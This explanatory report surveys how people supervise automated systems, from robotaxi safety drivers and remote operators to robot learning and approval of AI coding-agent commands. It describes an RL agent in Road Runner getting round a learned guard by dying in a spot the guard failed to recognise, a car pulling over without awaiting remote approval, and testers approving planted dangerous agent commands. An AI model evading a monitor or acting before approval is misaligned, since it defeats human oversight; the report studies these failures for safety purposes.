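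Operators might also learn to dismiss real trouble as another test. A company could reduce that risk by requiring the same response to both and telling operators only afterwards which it was. A closed track would be sensible for any test that changes how the car steers or brakes, even though operators are probably more alert there.

### Practice in handling failures

Training can help operators recognise a failure and act correctly, but telling them about failures is not enough. In the Volvo experiment, a half-hour class on what the car could not detect made little difference to how many drivers hit the obstacle.

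Practice works better, at least for the failure that people have practised. Casner, Geven and Williams (2013), in *The Effectiveness of Airline Pilot Training for Abnormal Events*, gave 18 airline pilots three emergencies that their regular training covered. The pilots responded appropriately and much alike when the emergencies came in the familiar way, but their responses were less appropriate and varied widely when the same emergencies came unexpectedly. They had learned what to do once they knew what was happening, but had much less practice at working out what was happening. Safety drivers who practise with a dummy on a closed track, as Uber's did, probably have the same gap.

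The benefit of training also fades. *Factors That Influence Skill Decay and Retention* (Arthur, Bennett and colleagues, 1998) combined results from 53 articles and found that skill loss was negligible right after training but reached about 1.4 standard deviations after more than a year without practice. Skill declined more on mental tasks than on physical ones, so an operator would probably forget how to diagnose a failure sooner than how to brake.

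An update to the system can also make practice outdated before operators forget it. A better programme would use short, frequent sessions with varied, unannounced failures, including any that engineers have found since the last session. Whether such practice reduces crashes is unknown.

### Conversation and small tasks

Waymo also gives test drivers small mental tasks on monotonous drives. Drivers answer questions about the weather or road conditions by pressing a button on the steering wheel, according to CleanTechnica, which gives no figures on how well the tasks work.

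Cockram and colleagues tested a conversational agent with 40 people in a car that drove itself around a closed track at up to 50 km/h. After about half an hour of more varied driving, the car began seven monotonous laps of three minutes each. On the sixth lap, 25 participants talked for two minutes with the agent, which was built on OpenAI's GPT-4 and asked what they could see around them. The other 15 sat in silence. Participants rated their sleepiness from 1 to 9 before the drive, at the start of the fifth lap and at the start of the seventh.

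Sleepiness fell after the conversation, while the silent group ended the drive sleepier than it started. The groups differed significantly only in the last rating (p = .028). The difference in how their sleepiness changed over time had an effect size of η² = .13, just under the usual threshold for a large effect (.14).

However, the last rating came about a minute after the conversation ended, so the benefit may have been brief. The participants also rated themselves, and they knew the study was about a digital agent. Cockram and colleagues did not analyse how well people took over afterwards. Some participants said the agent made it harder to focus on the road, and one reached for the steering wheel when it first spoke, apparently mistaking it for a takeover request.

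Some evidence suggests that conversation also improves takeovers. In simulator research by Mahajan and colleagues, summarised by Cockram and colleagues, a voice agent spoke every three minutes during a half-hour automated drive. Drivers were less sleepy with the agent and had no microsleeps, and in a follow-up, drivers with the agent were 39 percent more likely to take over successfully. But those drivers were waiting for a takeover request, while a test driver has to notice failures that the system doesn't announce. In experiments by Parasuraman and colleagues, people were worse at noticing such failures when they had other tasks. Questions about the road are therefore safer than trivia, because the operator has to look outside to answer them.

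### Safeguards that do not depend on the operator

Automatic emergency braking can prevent a crash even when the operator fails to watch, recognise the danger or act. It also reacts faster than a person. When Volvo simulated the Tempe crash, its own system avoided the pedestrian in most variations.

Collision warning combined with automatic braking has a good record in ordinary traffic, unlike the other measures. *Effectiveness of forward collision warning and autonomous emergency braking systems in reducing front-to-rear crash rates* (Cicchino, 2017) compared police-reported crashes of cars with and without these systems. Cars with both ran into the vehicle ahead about half as often. Most of their drivers were driving by hand, so the figure may not apply to a self-driving test car supervised by an operator.

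Automatic braking can fail together with the driving system it backs up, as it did in the two Ford crashes, where it did not engage. In Philadelphia, the car detected the stationary vehicle 0.4 seconds before impact but did not classify it as a threat with enough confidence to brake. Ford told the NTSB that it would not expect current automatic braking systems to brake for a stationary vehicle at night and at highway speed. Ford had also designed its adaptive cruise control to ignore stationary vehicles when the car was travelling above 65 mph, because it was concerned about false alarms. The driving system and the emergency brakes both relied on radar and a forward camera, so a vehicle that was hard for one to identify was likely to be hard for the other.

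A backup with its own sensors and software would be less likely to fail on the same object as the main system, but it also has to be switched on. Ford's customers could disable emergency braking and still use hands-free driving, and Uber had switched off Volvo's emergency braking system.

From September 2029, a US rule will require most new cars to brake automatically and avoid stationary vehicles at up to 62 mph, including at night, and pedestrians at up to 45 mph. Between 62 and 90 mph, cars must brake but don't have to avoid a collision, which could still save lives. The NTSB calculated that a car travelling at 74 mph would hit a stationary vehicle at about 39 mph if it began braking at the distance needed to stop from 62 mph. It cites research that puts the risk of serious or fatal injury at 76 percent for an impact at 74 mph and below 1 percent for one at 39 mph.

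The table names the condition that each measure mainly addresses.

| Measure | Condition | Best evidence | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaze cameras and alerts | Watching | Alerts 50 seconds sooner than steering sensors (AAA) | Cannot detect an operator who looks without thinking |
| Second operator | Watching, recognising | Co-driver delayed fatigue in a simulator (Bier and colleagues) | Each may rely on the other |
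| Breaks and short shifts | Watching | Injury risk doubled between breaks in a factory (Tucker and colleagues) | Little effect on complacency |
| Planted test events | Watching, recognising | Bursts of practice with feedback helped people find rare targets (Wolfe and colleagues) | Realistic failures are dangerous on a road |
| Failure practice | Recognising, acting correctly | Pilots handled familiar emergencies well (Casner and colleagues) | Transfers poorly to surprises, and fades |
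| Conversation and small tasks | Watching | Lower sleepiness after two minutes of talk (Cockram and colleagues) | May distract, and the benefit may be brief |
| Independent braking | None; limits harm when the operator fails | About half as many rear-end crashes in ordinary cars (Cicchino) | May miss the same hazards as the driving software |

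## Operators who supervise from a distance

Gaze cameras and second operators work only if somebody is in the car. When a company removes that person, the remaining human backup works at a desk, sometimes on another continent, and sees the street through the car's cameras. A few of these remote workers could prevent a crash, but most can only help a car that has stopped or can't determine how to proceed.

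### Advising, driving and watching

A remote assistant can only give the car advice. Aurora (2026), which runs driverless trucks, told US Senator Edward Markey that its remote staff cannot steer, brake or accelerate a truck, and that a truck that gets no reply should find a safe place to stop by itself. Waymo wrote to Markey that its agents do not watch cars for signs of trouble and that the requests they answer are not meant for avoiding collisions in real time. So nobody is watching when a silent failure happens. By design, the first of the five conditions is not met, and only the software can prevent the crash.

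A remote driver who has been at the controls all along can prevent a crash much as an ordinary driver can. Someone who takes over a stuck car is only rescuing it, and may cause a crash while doing so. Tesla told Markey that it uses remote driving as a last resort. Its staff can take control only when the car is moving at 2 mph or less, and they cannot drive it faster than 10 mph.

In remote monitoring, a person watches moving cars and can press a button to stop them. Of the three jobs, this is closest to the test driver's. A remote monitor could prevent a crash that develops slowly, such as when a car is heading for a flooded underpass, but rarely one that leaves two or three seconds to act. Stopping can also be the wrong response, for example on a railway crossing. Zoox told Markey that its remote staff monitor the fleet but that they get involved only after a car requests help, which makes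 the job closer to remote assistance.

### How delays add up

Remote driving adds delay both before and after the driver reacts. The car has to compress its video and send it over the network before the driver can see a pedestrian, and the driver's brake command then has to travel back to the car.

Suppose a car is travelling at 30 mph when a pedestrian steps out 28 metres ahead. An attentive person takes one second to react, and the car then brakes at 0.7 g. The table uses Waymo's median one-way delays, 150 milliseconds for its US centres and 250 for those abroad. Waymo's remote staff do not drive its cars, so the example only shows how similar delays would affect a remote driver.

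| Who brakes | Time before braking | Distance needed to stop | Speed on reaching the pedestrian |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator in the car | 1.0 s | 27 m | Stops in time |
| Remote driver, 150 ms each way | 1.3 s | 31 m | 13 mph |
| Remote driver, 250 ms each way | 1.5 s | 33 m | 19 mph |
| Remote worker who first needs 5 s to connect | 6.3 s | 98 m | 30 mph |

The network delay adds only 4 to 7 metres, but here that is enough to turn a stop into a collision. Joining late adds far more. The last row is also an optimistic estimate, because it leaves out the time the worker needs to understand an unfamiliar scene.

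Delay makes steering harder too. The remote driver reacts to where the car was a moment ago, and the car moves further before the correction arrives, so the driver can easily steer too late and then too much.

*Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report by Senator Edward J. Markey's office based on replies from seven companies, states that May Mobility's one-way delay was usually 100 to 140 milliseconds but could reach 500. Tesla provided no delay figures, although it lets staff drive its cars remotely. Markey's office cites research suggesting that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous, but it found no equivalent threshold for remote assistance.

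### What the screens leave out

Vay, a company whose employees drive cars remotely on public roads, gives each driver three screens, a steering wheel with force feedback, and headphones that play the sound of the street. The driver still can't feel the car slow down or lean in a bend, so the display shows acceleration as a number. The cameras' field of view is also fixed, so a driver who leans forward to look around a parked van sees nothing new.

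A remote operator who joins midway also hasn't seen what happened in the previous minute. If they connect two seconds after a cyclist disappears behind a lorry, they see only the lorry, while an operator in the car may remember that the cyclist is there.

Hans and Adamy (2025), in *Learning from Disengagements*, studied 25 of Vay's remote drivers during their training in Las Vegas. The trainees drove 14,292 km in daylight and dry weather, on streets with speed limits of up to 35 mph. A safety driver sat in each car, and the trainees announced each action beforehand so that the safety driver could tell if the car didn't do it. Safety drivers had to take control 183 times because of a trainee's mistake, or about once every 3.5 hours.

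Trainees often recognised what was ahead but responded badly. In 35 cases they braked too late for a sign or a traffic light. Trainees with less than 200 km of experience accounted for 27 of these, and in 25 of the 27 they had already called out the sign or light. Hans and Adamy suggest that the lack of physical feedback may be the cause. In another 41 cases the car was about to leave its lane, usually to the left and often at low speed. This happened about once every 120 km among the least experienced trainees and once every 1,450 km among the rest.

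Most of the improvement came in the first 400 km. Some of it may be due to which trainees stayed, since all 25 contributed data at the lowest level of experience but only 16 at the highest. Hans works for Vay. The study does not compare the trainees' remote driving with their driving in an ordinary car. It also excludes technical failures, so it does not measure how often the connection failed. Still, it is good evidence that an ordinary driving licence is not enough preparation for remote driving.

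### Tesla's remote drivers

A remote operator was driving in two of the 17 automated-car crashes that Tesla had reported to NHTSA up to March 2026. NHTSA requires companies to report certain crashes of automated cars, but Tesla kept its descriptions of them confidential until May 2026. Electrek's *Tesla finally reveals what happened in 17 ‘Robotaxi’ crashes* summarises each one.

Tesla robotaxis crashed twice in Austin while remote operators were driving them, both times with a Tesla employee in the car as a safety monitor. In July 2025 the car would not move forward, and the monitor requested help. The remote operator drove it "up the curb and made contact with a metal fence", according to the filing quoted in Engadget's *New crash data highlights the slow progress of Tesla's robotaxis*. The car was going 8 mph, and someone suffered a minor injury. In January 2026 another remote operator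 drove into a construction barricade at 9 mph.

A third crash followed in Houston in May 2026. Tesla's filing, quoted in Electrek's *Tesla remote operator crashed a ‘Robotaxi’ in Houston, NHTSA data shows* (2026), describes a remote operator trying to get a car out of a dead-end road. The car went onto a grassy slope and hit a hidden tree stump at 2 mph.

In *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans*, the newsletter Motorhead (2026) counted five Tesla crashes under remote driving in NHTSA's data as of late November. In two of the reports, Tesla had not marked a remote operator in the field for the driver, so only the written description shows that there was one. Motorhead found no such crash in more than 2,700 reports from Waymo and Zoox. NHTSA warns in its *Standing General Order 2021-01 Incident Report* that the data may be incomplete or unverified.

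Tesla's crash reports cover only crashes, so Electrek's observation that every remote intervention in them ended in a collision does not show how often remote operators crash. Calculating that rate would require knowing how often they drive Tesla's cars, which the company has not disclosed. The three crashes with published details suggest that rescuing a stuck car is harder than it sounds, and that Tesla's speed cap is useful. Monitors were present at the two Austin crashes but did not prevent them, perhaps because each had just handed the problem to someone else.

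Waymo has a more limited tool for a similar problem. A specially trained employee can prompt a stopped car to move off a fast road at 2 mph, with the steering at fixed angles. As of February 2026, Waymo had used it only in training.

### After a collision

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car run by Cruise. The Cruise car also hit her and stopped. Its software misclassified the collision as a side impact and the car began to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet.

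Cruise hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to investigate. The firm reported in January 2024 that the car had contacted the remote assistance centre and sent a three-second, low-resolution video. But the software started the pullover without waiting for approval, so the remote staff had no real chance to prevent it. Exponent, an engineering firm that examined the crash for the same investigation, concluded that an alert human driver would have noticed the impact and would not have driven on without checking.

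Network delay matters little here, because a stationary car can wait. A remote worker could have prevented the dragging if the software had kept the car stopped until somebody confirmed that the area around and under it was clear, provided that the cameras showed enough. While it waits, though, the car may block traffic or be hit by another vehicle.

Waymo told Markey that it designs its cars to pull over after a collision, with or without a person's confirmation. The sequence was different in Santa Monica on 23 January 2026, when a Waymo car travelling at 17 mph braked but hit a nine-year-old who had run out between stopped vehicles, causing minor injuries. According to NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), the car stopped in its lane, and a remote agent helped only after the crash, by calling 911 and later directing the car to the kerb.

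### A wrong answer about a school bus

Remote assistance can also make a cautious car less safe. On 12 January 2026 in Austin, an empty Waymo car stopped for a school bus that was picking up children with its red lights flashing and stop arms out. The car sent remote assistance the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" An agent in Michigan answered "No", and the car drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out. No crash occurred. These details come from the NTSB's preliminary report, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), which does not yet give a cause. A month earlier, Waymo had announced a software recall of 3,067 vehicles after a federal investigation into its cars passing school buses.

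Markey's office asks whether the agent held a US driving licence, because Waymo's agents in the Philippines need only a local one, but this agent was in Michigan. A quarter-second delay would not explain the mistake either, since the bus was stationary and its signals stayed on. Human drivers also wrongly passed the bus. Waymo measures its agents on speed as well as accuracy, which could encourage hasty answers, though there is no evidence that it did so here.

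All seven companies assured Markey that their software would ignore dangerous advice. That is plausible when the software can check the advice itself. Waymo gives the example of a car that delayed following a suggested path because a cyclist was about to cross it. In Austin, however, the software had requested help with the same fact it needed to detect a wrong answer.

### How many cars one person can help

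According to Waymo's *Advice not control* (2026), about 70 remote agents were on duty at any time in February 2026 for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles, or one for every 43. About half of the agents were in the Philippines. Seventy agents on duty around the clock provide 11,760 hours a week, or at most 106 seconds for each of the 400,000 weekly trips, which is too little time to watch every trip.

Whether such a ratio is enough depends on how often the cars need help, which all seven companies refused to tell Markey. Suppose each car needs help 2 percent of the time, for example for 72 seconds every hour, and that the requests are unrelated. If one person looks after N cars, the chance that at least two need help at a given moment is

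**1 − 0.98^N − N × 0.02 × 0.98^(N−1)**

The two terms subtracted are the chances that no car needs help and that exactly one does.

| Cars per person | Average workload | Two or more need help at once | A new request coincides with another |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 20% | 1.6% of the time | 17% |
| 20 | 40% | 6% of the time | 32% |
| 40 | 80% | 19% of the time | 55% |

An operator supervising 20 cars has nothing to do for more than half the shift, yet nearly a third of requests arrive while another car needs help. The real figures would be somewhat worse, because cars that have to wait need attention for longer.

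Sharing staff across the whole fleet makes it much less likely that a car will have to wait for help. If Waymo's cars needed help 1 percent of the time, about 30 of the 3,000 would need it at a typical moment, and unrelated requests would almost never occupy all 70 agents. If each agent instead had a separate group of 43 cars, two or more cars in a group would need help at once about 7 percent of the time. Waymo does pool its agents, but it sends each request to someone certified for that task, so fewer than 70 may be able to answer it.

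Pooling stops working when the requests have a common cause. If a power cut put out the traffic lights in a district with 300 cars, and each car reached a dark junction and sent a request about once every two minutes, agents would receive 150 requests a minute. At 30 seconds per request, 70 agents could answer 140 a minute, so the queue would keep growing even if the other 2,700 cars needed nothing. Waymo said that a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025 had caused a spike in requests to confirm what to do at dark traffic lights, and that slow responses had added to the congestion.

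Zoox told Markey that it tracks how busy its remote staff are and can call in more people, transfer requests to another centre or make fewer cars available. Those steps suit a busy Friday evening better than a sudden blackout, when hundreds of cars are already in traffic. It is better to judge a staffing ratio against the largest number of cars that a single fault could stop at once.

### Who still has a person in the car

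By late 2026, Waymo and Zoox were carrying paying passengers with no operator in the car, but both still used test drivers during development. *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* describes starting in a new area with manual driving, then putting a trained operator in a car that drives itself, and finally removing the operator. Motional typically still had a person in the vehicle in March 2026, according to Markey's office.

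Tesla began removing its safety monitors on 22 January 2026, and its driverless cars had covered nearly 2 million miles by the end of September, according to Motorhead. In July, Electrek reported that Tesla did not yet use faster routes without someone in the car. On 3 September the company put a small number of Cybercabs into commercial service in Austin. NHTSA's *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026) notes that these vehicles have no permanently attached steering wheel or pedals, so an employee riding in one could not take over the way a test driver does.

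## When operators' interventions are also training data

A test driver who brakes for a cyclist may prevent a crash. The driver also gives engineers a recording of a moment when the software seemed about to fail, which they can use to find and fix the error. In some robotics laboratories, the learning algorithm trains directly on each correction, without engineers having to examine it.

These two uses of an intervention conflict. If the driver brakes four seconds before the car would reach the cyclist, the cyclist is safe, but nobody learns whether the car would have braked by itself a second later. If the driver waits until two seconds before, the recording shows that the software was late, but the driver has very little time to stop. Tesla's engineers gave this reason for telling some test drivers to wait before intervening.

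How long an operator should wait before intervening depends on how much harm a mistake would do. In *Hierarchical Residual Policy Learning for Real-World Mobile Manipulation with Sparse Human Guidance* (2026), a trained operator supervised a robot doing chores and stepped in when failure was "imminent but still recoverable", such as when the gripper began to let go while out of line with a plate. Stepping in slightly late there spoils one attempt at a chore. On a road, an operator following the same rule might have a second or less to act once a failure becomes obvious.

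### Simulating what the car would have done

Waymo's way around the conflict is to let the test driver take over early and simulate the rest. Schwall, Daniel and colleagues (2020), in *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data*, describe the method:

1. The simulator starts with the car's position, speed and acceleration at the moment of the takeover. It feeds the recorded sensor data to the driving software and works out how the car would have moved over the next few seconds.
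2. It checks whether the car's simulated path overlaps with the recorded path of any other road user. If not, Waymo counts no contact.
3. If the paths overlap, the simulator replaces the other road user's recorded movement with a model of how a person would brake or swerve to avoid a collision.
4. If the two still touch, Waymo estimates how serious the collision would have been from the speed, the angle and what the car hit.

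The third step is necessary because people react to what the car does. Suppose the car slows for a pedestrian who doesn't intend to cross, and the test driver overrides it and speeds up again, so the vehicle behind never has to brake. If the simulated car slows down while that vehicle repeats its recorded movement, the vehicle hits it, although a real driver would probably have slowed too.

Waymo applied this to 6.1 million miles that its cars drove around Phoenix with test drivers in 2019. Over those miles and another 65,000 with nobody at the wheel, the cars had 18 actual contacts with other road users, some of them trivial. The simulations added 29 that the test drivers had apparently prevented. Five of the eight most serious events, in which an airbag went off or would have, were simulated, so a list of actual collisions would have left out most of them.

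In 14 of the 18 actual contacts, another vehicle rear-ended the Waymo car, which a test driver can seldom prevent, so the total is not a count of the operators' failures either.

The simulated figure depends on how other people's behavior is modeled. Waymo's model gave a single response to each situation, while real drivers vary. As an invented example, suppose the driver behind has 1.5 seconds to react. The model always reacts in 1.2 seconds, but one real driver in five needs more than 1.5. In 100 such events, the simulation would show no collisions, while real traffic would produce about 20. Schwall and colleagues call such simulations informative but not definitive, and note that modeling a range of responses is possible but more complex. Waymo was also assessing its own product with its own models.

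It did run each simulation with the software that was in the car at the time. Its engineers had since used the same events to improve newer versions, so simulating with those versions could have made the result look better than it should.

Waymo now carries passengers with no operator in the car, so it can see directly how those trips end. Simulation still matters where test drivers ride along, such as when the company enters a new city. Simulation also weakens the case for telling drivers to wait before taking over, since an early takeover no longer completely hides what would have happened without it. But the earlier the driver takes over, the more seconds the simulator has to cover, and the more the result depends on guesses about what other people would have done.

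### Why disengagement counts mislead

Counting takeovers is much easier than simulating each one. Schwall and colleagues found that more than 99.9 percent of disengagements would have ended without any contact. Since they simulated 29 contacts, there must have been at least 29,000 disengagements. Their definition covers every switch to manual control, including routine ones, so it is broader than the one California used. Even so, a count of disengagements is a poor guide to collisions when fewer than one event in 1,000 would have led to one.

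The count also includes needless takeovers and leaves out dangers that nobody noticed. Zhao and colleagues note that operators' ability to supervise the software shifts as the software changes, so subtracting a fixed error won't correct the count.

In this invented example, a company's count falls by more than two thirds even though its software stays the same. Each row covers 10,000 miles and adds a change to the row above.

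| Change | Dangerous errors | Caught | Missed | Needless takeovers | Reported count |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 40 | 36 | 4 | 64 | 100 |
| Operators grow used to the car and halve their needless takeovers | 40 | 36 | 4 | 32 | 68 |
| They also watch less closely | 40 | 30 | 10 | 32 | 62 |
| The company moves to easier roads | 20 | 15 | 5 | 16 | 31 |

The reported count drops from 100 to 31, but missed errors rise from four to five, and there would have been ten on the original roads. Anyone who saw only the last column would conclude that the car had become about three times better.

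Song, Chitturi and Noyce (2021), in *Automated Vehicle Crash Sequences*, studied 168 crashes in California from 2015 to 2019 in which the car had been driving itself. Waymo had 15 crashes per million test miles and Cruise had 67, but Song and colleagues warn that these rates do not show how safe the software was, because operators were intervening.

Of the 168 crashes, 24 percent included a disengagement, and the collision was the next event after 68 percent of those disengagements. The sample contains only crashes, so these figures don't show that taking over is dangerous. In the studies that Song and colleagues review, fewer than one disengagement in 100 led to a crash. The 68 percent figure suggests that when a takeover fails to prevent a crash, it often comes too late for the driver to do anything else.

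California has dropped its disengagement reports, but robot companies have begun to publish similar figures. Physical Intelligence, which develops AI models for robots, presents results from customers who measure success by how often people intervene. One of them, Ultra, reports that its robots packed orders for a full shift at 96.4 percent autonomy. That figure helps a warehouse manager judge how much labour the robots save, but it doesn't measure how many mistakes the supervisor overlooked or how bad they would have been.

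### A classifier that imitates its guard

A learning algorithm could learn to predict operators' interventions, which would make fuller use of them than counting them does. If it predicted them well enough, the human operator would no longer be needed. *Trial without Error* (Saunders, Sastry and colleagues, 2017) tested this idea on three Atari video games.

The program playing each game used reinforcement learning, in which software tries actions and repeats those that earn reward. Such software normally has to make a mistake before it can learn to avoid it. Saunders and colleagues wanted the program to learn without ever making certain mistakes, so they chose an outcome in each game to treat as a catastrophe. The catastrophe was moving the paddle close to the bottom of the screen in Pong, shooting one's own defensive barriers in Space Invaders, and losing a life on the first level in Road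 Runner.

For about four and a half hours, one researcher watched every frame of a slowed-down game. Whenever the program chose a catastrophic action, the researcher blocked it and substituted a safe one, and the program received a penalty. The researchers then trained a classifier, called the Blocker, to imitate these decisions. They set it to block too much rather than too little. The Blocker then replaced the person, and the game ran at full speed for another 12 to 24 hours.

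In Pong and Space Invaders, the program learned to play well and caused no catastrophes. Without a guard, it caused more than 10,000 in each game. In Pong, the same Blocker even stopped a program that the researchers had previously rewarded for entering the forbidden zone.

The Blocker worked less well in Road Runner. Dying at the right moment on the first level lets the player repeat it, which earns more points than moving on to the harder second level. An early version of the Blocker prevented the usual way of doing this, but after 16 million frames the program learned to wait in the top right corner of the screen for the coyote to kill it. The Blocker apparently failed to detect the danger in that unfamiliar position, and deaths rose almost to the level of a program with no guard. The researchers spent 20 minutes correcting mistakes in the human labels and retrained the Blocker, which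 cut the death rate by a factor of 20. The final rate was one death per 10,000 frames, compared with one per 200 without a guard.

To test whether the program would eventually stop needing a guard, Saunders and colleagues penalised catastrophes without blocking them. The program never stopped causing them, in Pong mainly because it kept forgetting what it had learned. As it continued to learn, its probability of choosing a catastrophic action in a dangerous position drifted between one in a billion and 30 percent. When the researchers switched learning off, attempted catastrophes fell from about 12 per 1,000 games to 3, and to none once they also removed the randomness from its choices. A learning system that has behaved well for a long time may therefore still need its guard.

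The method also needs a great deal of human labour when catastrophes are rare. Saunders and colleagues estimate it as

**total time = time per observation × observations per catastrophe × catastrophes needed**

In Pong, the person took 0.8 seconds per observation and saw one attempted catastrophe in every 166 observations. Training the Blocker required 120 attempted catastrophes, which works out to about four and a half hours of watching. Once the program had learned to avoid the forbidden zone, attempts fell to about one in 100,000 observations. At that rate, collecting 120 would have taken 110 days around the clock, or more than a year of 40-hour weeks, to teach one very simple rule. For Montezuma's Revenge, a harder game that takes far longer to explore, the estimate was at least a year of watching.

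The conditions also favoured the person. The researchers could slow the games down, and they chose only catastrophes that a player could avoid at the last moment, neither of which is possible in a road test.

### Robots that learn from corrections

In later robot research, the operator only has to correct enough mistakes for the robot to improve, rather than stop every one. *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2024) presents HIL-SERL, a system in which a person watches a robot arm practise and takes over with a hand controller when the arm gets stuck or is about to do something it can't recover from. The robot learns from these corrections, from 20 to 30 demonstrations, and from a reward for completing the task.

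The robots learned to insert memory cards, assemble shelves and fit a car dashboard panel, among other tasks. On nearly every task they succeeded in all 100 test attempts after 1 to 2.5 hours of training, though learning to fit a timing belt took 6 hours. Robots that only imitated people had an average success rate of 49.7 percent, even though they received a similar number of human corrections in most tasks. A robot that succeeded in all 100 attempts could still fail occasionally.

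The corrections mattered a lot on some tasks. With 200 demonstrations but no corrections, the robot inserted a memory card successfully 48 percent of the time and never completed the dashboard task. But it learned to flip an object in a pan with 100 percent success without any corrections. Luo and colleagues also left corrections out when they taught a robot to whip a block out of a Jenga tower, because stepping in was impractical.

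In *π*0.6*, Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025) applied a related method at Physical Intelligence to longer jobs, such as assembling cardboard boxes for a factory. In each of two rounds of training, the robots made 600 attempts alone and 360 in which an expert could take over. If each supervised attempt had lasted ten minutes, the limit in the tests, each round would have needed 60 hours of supervision. The final robot folded and labelled boxes successfully about 90 percent of the time. Amin and colleagues use corrections mainly to fix large mistakes, because taking over disrupts the robot's work and even experts intervene inconsistently. They used no corrections for folding T-shirts and shorts, and the robot still succeeded more than 90 percent of the time.

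Corrections can also reinforce the mistakes they fix. A reinforcement learning algorithm estimates how good a situation is partly from what usually follows it. If a person rescues the robot every time it jams a part, success often follows jamming, and the algorithm may come to rate a jam as a good position. Luo and colleagues warn operators against repeatedly making long interventions that finish the task, because these interventions make the robot's estimates too optimistic.

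*Q-OIL* (Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues, 2026) deals with this by rewarding the correction itself while preventing that reward from spreading back to the actions that made it necessary. The paper also reports a study of when people intervene, in which eight people supervised a simulated robot on three tasks. They tended to step in when the robot's progress had stalled over a period, rather than in response to a single bad action. Their corrections were often worse than what the trained robot would later do in the same position. Waiting for a stall is sensible when a robot is fumbling with a part, but it would be a poor habit in a test driver, because a car may be making good progress along its route when it is about to hit someone.

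When mistakes do little harm, the conflict between safety and learning nearly disappears. In *Mulligan* (2026), an operator supervised all 1,009 of a robot's attempts at three real tasks while it was learning. Together they completed 98 percent of the attempts, even though the robot often failed alone at first. The operator also had less to do as training went on. In the study of household chores, the share of the robot's recorded steps under human control fell from 15–20 percent to 0–3 percent.

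Researchers are again automating the operator's job, as Saunders and colleagues tried to do. *UniIntervene* (2026) reports 57 percent fewer human interventions than HIL-SERL on five tasks, with a higher success rate. In *One Demonstration Is Enough for Real-World Robotic Reinforcement Learning* (2026), automatic corrections trained robots at least as fast as human corrections did on five of six tasks. *UniIntervene++* (2026) describes software that decides when to step in, what to do and when to hand back control, with the person only as a last resort. This saves labour, but the person then has to watch both the robot and the software that corrects it, and both usually work.

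### What an update does to the operator

All of these systems change as they learn. A test car's behavior can change overnight, and an operator relying on experience with the old version can misjudge the new one.

Suppose a car used to fail to brake for stopped vehicles once in 100,000 approaches, and an update raises this to once in 100. The operator sees the car approach a stopped lorry without braking, at a point by which it would have braked in 99 percent of normal approaches. By the formula for the waiting problem, an operator who relies on experience with the old version should put the chance of failure at about 0.1 percent, but with the new version it is about 50 percent. The operator therefore waits, despite being alert and reasoning correctly from that experience.

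Operators correct this slowly through experience. An operator who meets five stopped vehicles a shift, with a 1 percent chance of failure at each, still has a 37 percent chance of seeing no failure in the first 20 shifts (0.99^100 ≈ 0.37). A second operator in the car doesn't help much if both learned from the old version. A company can update its whole fleet at once, so all its operators may be wrong on the same day.

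Companies cannot assume that each update is an improvement. Zhao and colleagues point out that a system can become more reliable on average while individual updates make it worse, and that a forecast based on the past trend won't reflect the decline until the next failure. After the first round of training, the box-assembling robots succeeded more often but completed fewer boxes per hour, and only the second round improved both.

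After each update, a testing programme would need to check at least the following:

- **Old failures.** Waymo keeps the scenes in which its test drivers took over and can run new software on them. This finds old mistakes that have returned, but not new kinds of mistake.
- **Normal behaviour.** If the car now brakes later or passes cyclists more closely, operators need to know before they drive, because they judge trouble by comparison with what is normal.
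- **The operators.** A miss probability measured with the old version may not hold for the new one, so the company has to stage failures again, including the kinds that the update made more likely.
- **Automatic guards.** A monitor trained on the old behaviour may not recognise the new, as the Blocker did not in Road Runner.

Road testing alone cannot quickly establish how often a new version needs intervention. To be 95 percent confident that it needs intervention less than once in 10,000 miles, a company has to drive about 30,000 miles without one. Fifty cars averaging 25 mph for eight hours a day would take three days. For a rate of once in a million miles, the same fleet would need 300 days, and the company would probably have updated the software again by then.

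Zhao and colleagues partly solve this with a statistical method that counts miles driven by the old version towards the new one. It works only if the company can justify a belief about how the two versions' failure rates compare, using evidence such as simulation and repeated tests. Until the company has that evidence, the cautious course is to treat a major update as a new car, with lower speeds, easier roads and a second operator.

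## People supervising AI agents

An AI agent that writes software issues commands to read files, edit code and run programs, and sometimes to publish something or change a database through its owner's accounts. Nearly all are harmless, but a single bad command can destroy a company's records. The person responsible can approve commands before they run, or let the agent work and interrupt it when something looks wrong.

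Much of the data on how people supervise AI agents comes from Anthropic, which sells the programming agent Claude Code. The company benefits if customers conclude that they can safely approve fewer actions themselves, so its figures call for some caution. Until August 2026, Claude Code asked for approval by default. New sessions on its individual and team plans now start in auto mode, in which a second AI program checks risky commands and blocks those it classifies as dangerous, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

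### Whether anyone reads the prompts

Supervising an agent by approving its commands means reading each prompt before answering it. After many harmless prompts, people stop paying close attention to what they approve, a problem that Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls approval fatigue. Anthropic reports there that users accept 93 percent of prompts, and in August 2026 it gave the figure as 97 percent.

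People who read every prompt can still have a high approval rate. If one command in 10,000 is harmful, someone who refuses only the harmful ones will approve 99.99 percent of them. To find out whether people are reading the prompts, someone has to plant a command they should refuse and check whether they do.

Anthropic tested whether people supervising an AI agent would refuse a dangerous command. A research vendor hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study in an artificial environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the software replaced the text of one prompt with a clearly dangerous command, which could not actually run. Only 143 testers (13.6 percent) refused it. They refused about 17 percent of the dangerous commands that came early in a session, but about 5 percent of those that came after 50 or more other prompts.

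The testers had no code or customers of their own to lose, and some may have correctly assumed that no command could do harm in a test environment. A developer in charge of a live database would probably refuse dangerous commands more often. But even someone five times as likely to refuse them as these testers would still approve about a third. The published results don't include how often testers refused harmless commands, so readers can't tell whether testers failed to read the dangerous one or read it and misjudged it.

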